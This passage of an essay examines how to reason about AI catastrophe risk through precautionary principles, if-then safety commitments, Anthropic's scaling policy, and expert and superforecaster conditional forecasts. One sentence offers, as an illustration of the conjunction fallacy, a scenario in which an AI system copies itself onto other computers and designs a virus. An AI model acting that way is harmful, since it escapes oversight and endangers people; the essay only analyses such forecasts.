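Some people would ignore probabilities below a certain level, such as one in a million. The chance of dying on a short car journey is well below that, so a driver who followed this rule one journey at a time would never wear a seat belt. The driver could apply the rule to a lifetime of journeys instead, but then someone has to decide which risks to group together.

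Others put an upper limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it also implies that once losses are close to the limit, making them a thousand times larger hardly matters, which seems callous. Finally, some philosophers accept the conclusion and argue that every way of avoiding it is worse.

Warnings about AI don't usually need this kind of reasoning. Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and later at more than 10, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks. The objection is strong against a writer who says that one chance in a trillion would be enough. It may also apply to small individual efforts, because the decision to donate should depend on how much the donation changes the risk. Even if the risk is 5 percent, a single donation might change it by less than one part in a billion.

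### Precaution can point both ways

Governments have their own rule for uncertain dangers, the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, describes its core idea as taking measures against an activity that can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, even before science has fully established the link. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to show what the principle is meant to prevent. By the time scientists had proved that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to avoid severe harm.

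The philosopher Neil Manson showed that the principle is a family of rules that differ in three ways: how bad the damage has to be, how much we have to know about the link, and what we should do in response. In the strongest version, which Manson calls the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a remedy, however unlikely it is.

This version has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. There might be a jealous god who punishes people for believing in Pascal's, so the wager also gives a reason not to believe. Similarly, the remedy for one possible catastrophe might cause another. *Precautionary Principle*, a set of philosophy notes, illustrates this with greenhouse gases. They may cause a catastrophic rise in temperature, so by this reasoning we must ban them at once. But a sudden ban may lead to economic collapse, world war and nuclear holocaust, so by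 the same reasoning we must not ban them.

The catastrophe principle is no use in deciding whether to ban AI research, because it forbids both allowing the research and banning it. It forbids the research because that could lead to a ruinous singularity. It forbids a ban because countries might go to war to enforce it, or because a plague might come that only advanced AI could have stopped.

Manson's objection doesn't refute weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which require some evidence of danger and a proportionate remedy. Under such a rule, the evidence that AI speeds up AI research could justify monitoring and safety tests now, with stricter measures if the evidence grows. But *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves results that make two plausible versions hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary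 goods. Nearly everyone accepts some such trade-offs, so even a moderate rule leaves hard choices about how much to give up for safety.

### If-then commitments

People can prepare for a danger without first agreeing on how likely it is. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky describes if-then commitments, in which an AI developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it further.

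Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that determined users couldn't get this help and that terrorists couldn't steal the model. Someone who expects such a model next year can support the promise because it will bring safeguards soon, and someone who thinks such a model will never exist can also support the promise because it will require little more than some tests.

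This is a sound use of a conditional. The developer promises to keep checking whether the "if" has come true, so nobody has to treat it as settled or estimate its probability. But people do have to agree that this capability would call for these safeguards. They also need three practical things.

The first is a test. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon. Since they obviously can't do that, they can use harmless substitutes in a laboratory or, more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. A model that does badly on easy questions is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may only have memorised the answers. A model can also seem weak because the testers didn't know how to use it well.

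Developers also need a threshold clear enough that people can agree when a model has passed it. And they need time to react, so Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by starting the safeguards when tests suggest that the capability is close.

A buffer is harder to provide if AI is improving quickly. Anthropic (2026) plans to report on its models' risks every three to six months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple in six months. In an intelligence explosion, the time between "close" and "too late" could be even shorter.

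### What happened to the promises

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. In May 2025 Anthropic carried out the "then" part of its policy roughly as promised, switching on stricter safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content.

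The tests worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty, which is the purpose of a buffer, but it couldn't use such unclear results to persuade other companies or governments to act.

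The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This argument applies the test of alternative causes to a single company. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could have forced a costly pause.

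*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, and they doubted it would ever have paused. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep, although they worry that other companies will now weaken their own policies. The competitive problem is real, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise that can be dropped when it becomes hard to keep offers little protection. Anthropic later clarified that it is still free to pause if it thinks it should. In June it urged the whole industry to pause (Fortune, 2026), which would avoid the problem of stopping alone.

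The threshold that bears most directly on a singularity came up in November. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The automation of research must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency would normally each triple in a year, for a combined factor of 9, they would instead grow by a combined factor of 81.

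Even careful people with good access to the evidence couldn't agree whether this had happened. Anthropic's August risk report estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unpublished version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Cotra, who had not seen the confidential evidence, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

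On November 10, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Acting on an expectation is sensible here, because Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. But Zinner points out that the company hasn't published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

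Under the current policy, meeting the threshold doesn't require a pause. Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, to research much stronger security, and to test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had already finished one of the planned measures in October, an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards. The policy also describes a much more demanding standard, under which a developer would have to argue convincingly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following it alone.

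## How well do people judge conditional claims about AI?

People who use Carlsmith's six premises, expected-value calculations or if-then commitments have to suppose that something has happened and judge what would follow. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how supposing an event affects people's judgement. More recently, researchers have asked AI experts and skilled forecasters for conditional forecasts about AI, and events have already made some of the answers out of date.

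### Does supposing an event make it seem likelier?

Nordmann complains that what starts as an "if" ends up as a "when". Carroll (1978) tested something similar in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than did students who imagined Ford winning.

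In another experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the defending college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict more wins. Some students in both experiments also had to explain how the imagined event came about, but explaining it made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind. The lack of an effect on predicted wins suggests that this influence is real but unreliable.

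Other psychologists have found the same pattern. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. In one experiment, about 47 percent of residents who had imagined using cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who had only heard about its advantages.

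Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. Students who imagined catching an invented disease thought they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches, but less likely if the symptoms were obscure, such as an inflamed liver. A film about killer robots might therefore make a singularity seem more likely, while a page of growth equations might make it seem less likely.

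The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that the effect doesn't depend on vivid images, and that any task in which people temporarily treat a claim as true makes them more confident in it. While they do so, they look for evidence that fits the claim, read unclear evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. If he is right, asking people to suppose a claim with the word "if" can make them more confident in it, even without a story.

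In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a related mistake among professionals. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone.

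The invasion makes the suspension easier to believe because it gives a reason for it. Similarly, "an AI system copies itself onto other computers, designs a virus and wipes out humanity" may seem likelier than "humanity dies out", although it is only one of the ways humanity could die out. But the result doesn't show which of the two averages was wrong. People who hadn't thought of Poland may have underestimated the probability of a suspension, and a detailed scenario can remind forecasters of something they missed.

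These experiments support a modest version of Nordmann's worry. Supposing an event tends to make it seem somewhat more likely, but none of the experiments showed people coming to treat it as certain, and none was about a technology decades away. The effect should also apply to doubters, so someone who imagines how AI progress might stall will probably find a stall more likely afterwards. As a precaution, people can also explain how a different outcome could happen before giving a probability, which has reduced the bias in later experiments.

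### When does a conditional forecast count?

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't.

A forecast of C given A gets a score only if A happens. Otherwise the organisers cancel the question. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 conditional questions, each with a condition that has a 5 percent chance of coming true. Only about five of the answers will count. If the forecaster says 90 percent every time and the right figure is 70 percent, all five predicted outcomes will still happen about one time in six, making the forecaster look excellent.

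It is therefore very easy to be overconfident about what would follow from an unlikely event. No one can disprove "if there is a singularity, everyone will die" or "if there is a singularity, nobody will ever be ill again" until a singularity happens.

Forecasting platforms can reduce this problem by asking questions in pairs. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters answer once assuming that some earlier event happens and once assuming that it doesn't, so one of the two answers always applies. However, they may have to wait until 2100 for their scores, and if the answer is yes, few or no people will be left to score the forecasts.

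### Why a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what

Even a perfect forecast of C given A doesn't show that A makes C more likely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that advanced AI turns out to be very hard to control. In that case, governments will probably notice and sign a strict treaty. If AI turns out to be easier to control, they probably won't bother. Suppose also that a treaty halves the chance of a catastrophe in either case. In 1,000 possible futures, the number of catastrophes might be:

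| | With a treaty | Without a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very hard to control | 32 in 160 (20%) | 16 in 40 (40%) |
| AI is easier to control | 1 in 80 (1.25%) | 18 in 720 (2.5%) |
| All futures | 33 in 240 (14%) | 34 in 760 (4.5%) |

A forecaster who knows all this should put the chance of a catastrophe at 14 percent if there is a treaty and 4.5 percent if there isn't, even though a treaty halves the danger in this example. The forecast is higher with a treaty because a treaty is a sign that AI is hard to control. Someone who saw only the two forecasts might wrongly conclude that treaties triple the danger.

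Governments deciding whether to sign a treaty need to know what would happen with and without one, all else being equal. If all 1,000 futures had a treaty, 5 percent would end in catastrophe (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1.25%), compared with 10 percent if none did. Conditional forecasts can provide these figures only if forecasters answer separately for each level of difficulty, or if something unrelated to the danger, such as a coin toss, decides whether there is a treaty.

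### Finding out what would change people's minds

Conditional forecasts are still a good way to find out what people would treat as a warning sign. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), a report for the Forecasting Research Institute, draws on interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Each person named events that would considerably change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Some of these events were conditional on earlier ones, so the researchers call the result a tree.

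McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question about an event that would raise someone's estimate of extinction from 1 to 50 percent has little value if the event has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A question about a nearly certain event also has little value, because forecasters already expect it to happen.

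The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that will have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The best one asked whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. A famous bet about whether a computer would pass the Turing test was less than a twentieth as informative, which suggests that people often argue about milestones that wouldn't change their minds about the danger. But even the best question was only about 6 percent as informative as a question could be, so its answer would leave most of the uncertainty.

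The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether AI systems became very capable and whether researchers could align them with human goals. This difference would help explain why the two groups can watch the same progress and draw different conclusions, although the samples were too small for much confidence. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't separate the effects of expertise and opinion.

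*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out another limit of comparing people's answers to a shared list of conditional questions. People often disagree because they divide up the world differently, and then someone else's list may leave out what matters most to them. Forecasters are also predicting their own future opinions, and they may not change their minds as they expect. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether they do when the first answers arrive in 2030.

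### A condition that came true early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent on the condition, which has already been met, that AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments.

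Most participants didn't expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. The institute then ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. On the full test, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities and o3 scored 43.8 percent, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

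The participants had thought about what the capability would mean, but most were wrong by at least five years about when it would arrive. Readers who saw only their overall forecast for 2028 would have missed that the condition could change it fivefold. That is a good reason to publish conditional forecasts alongside unconditional ones, and to keep testing whether their conditions hold.

Experts who stood by their conditional forecasts should have moved from about 0.3 percent towards 1.5 percent once they heard the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that shows little sign of this. The median answer about a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent. The sample was different, so this doesn't show that anyone ignored their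 own earlier forecast. But it is a reason not to assume that people will act on a conditional as soon as its antecedent comes true.

Forecasters in the same survey also made the opposite mistake. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with language models to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

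The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, while the superforecasters expected 8 and 16 percent. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Both errors matter because a singularity requires AI to have abilities that change what happens outside tests. The trial is not good evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable than those it tested.

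The forecasters changed their views only slightly after learning the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if, in addition, AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The drop is encouraging, but it may not reflect the safeguards alone because, as in the treaty example, a world that adopts them probably differs in other ways too, such as by taking biosecurity more seriously.

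### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

The largest set of conditional forecasts about an intelligence explosion comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The research group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses (15 percent) replied. AI Impacts said in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that results from a 2024 wave were coming soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 wave as the latest large survey.

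Each participant got one of three questions about an explosion. The first version presented an argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback "could" make technology advance more than ten times as fast in under five years. The researchers then had to say how likely they found the argument "to be broadly correct". Their answers were spread remarkably evenly:

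| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | Share of 299 answers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The word "could" makes these answers hard to interpret. People who think a tenfold speed-up is possible but unlikely might either call the argument correct or reject it. The answers also don't show how soon these researchers expect AI to do nearly all research, because the question assumes that it does.

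The other versions avoid this problem because researchers answer with probabilities. In both, researchers must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much more demanding standard than AGI.

| What might follow high-level machine intelligence | Answers | Median chance within two years | Median chance within thirty years |
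|---|---|---|---|
| Technology improves dramatically faster worldwide, for example ten times as fast | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

Most of these researchers therefore expected a dramatic acceleration eventually but not quickly. The two-year column corresponds to the kind of singularity Good and Vinge described, while the thirty-year column would fit a transition slow enough for laws and institutions to adapt. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, concludes that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight. That is fair, but a median doesn't show how strongly the participants disagreed.

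The survey's forecasts also depended heavily on wording. In aggregate, participants gave a 50 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047. For full automation of labour, the date was 2116, although machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Even when the question was about high-level machine intelligence, participants who named a year for each probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. These differences make it unwise to rely on any single figure, though they don't prove that the answers are worthless.

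The date of 2047 was itself conditional, because participants had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a war that destroyed the laboratories. Saying only that researchers expect such machines by 2047 leaves out this condition.

People worried about AI might have been more likely to respond, but this probably didn't distort the results much. The invitation didn't mention risk, and only 7.6 percent of participants said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. That small share is also a weakness, because most of the answers came from people who know AI well but had given this question little thought.

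### Have forecasters expected too much or too little?

The survey's forecasts have been least accurate in mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that participants in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. They thought it would take more than ten years for AI to have an even chance of solving one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, and Anthropic's Claude helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

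Forecasters had already underestimated how well AI would do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. According to the EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Even a good forecaster can be surprised once, but several large misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck.

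Researchers haven't always underestimated AI progress, though. For 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2022, participants gave later dates in 2022. Physical tasks such as folding laundry may also take longer than the mathematics suggests.

Forecasts over a single year have done better. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters, most of whom follow AI closely, predicted AI's scores on five tests related to AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly right. The group did less well outside the tests, underestimating the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimating how much attention the public would pay to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting the consequences of human-level AI, so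 this record only slightly supports the group's median date of 2030 for such AI.

Experts don't consistently beat superforecasters at predicting AI progress. When the two groups disagree, experts tend to predict more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. As a result, their errors were smaller than the superforecasters' on the mathematics medal but larger on the laboratory trial.

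Long-range forecasts have steadily moved to earlier dates. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Forecasters who use evidence well should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the people making them have been slow to adjust. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because one shared surprise, the success of language models, could have caused most of the revisions.

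These errors are mainly about when AI will be able to do something. A researcher whose forecast for AI in mathematics was 20 years too late has good reason to expect human-level AI sooner. But they might still give only a 20 percent chance that technology would improve ten times as fast within two years of human-level AI, because that depends on how quickly AI's abilities are put to use in further research, factories and elsewhere.
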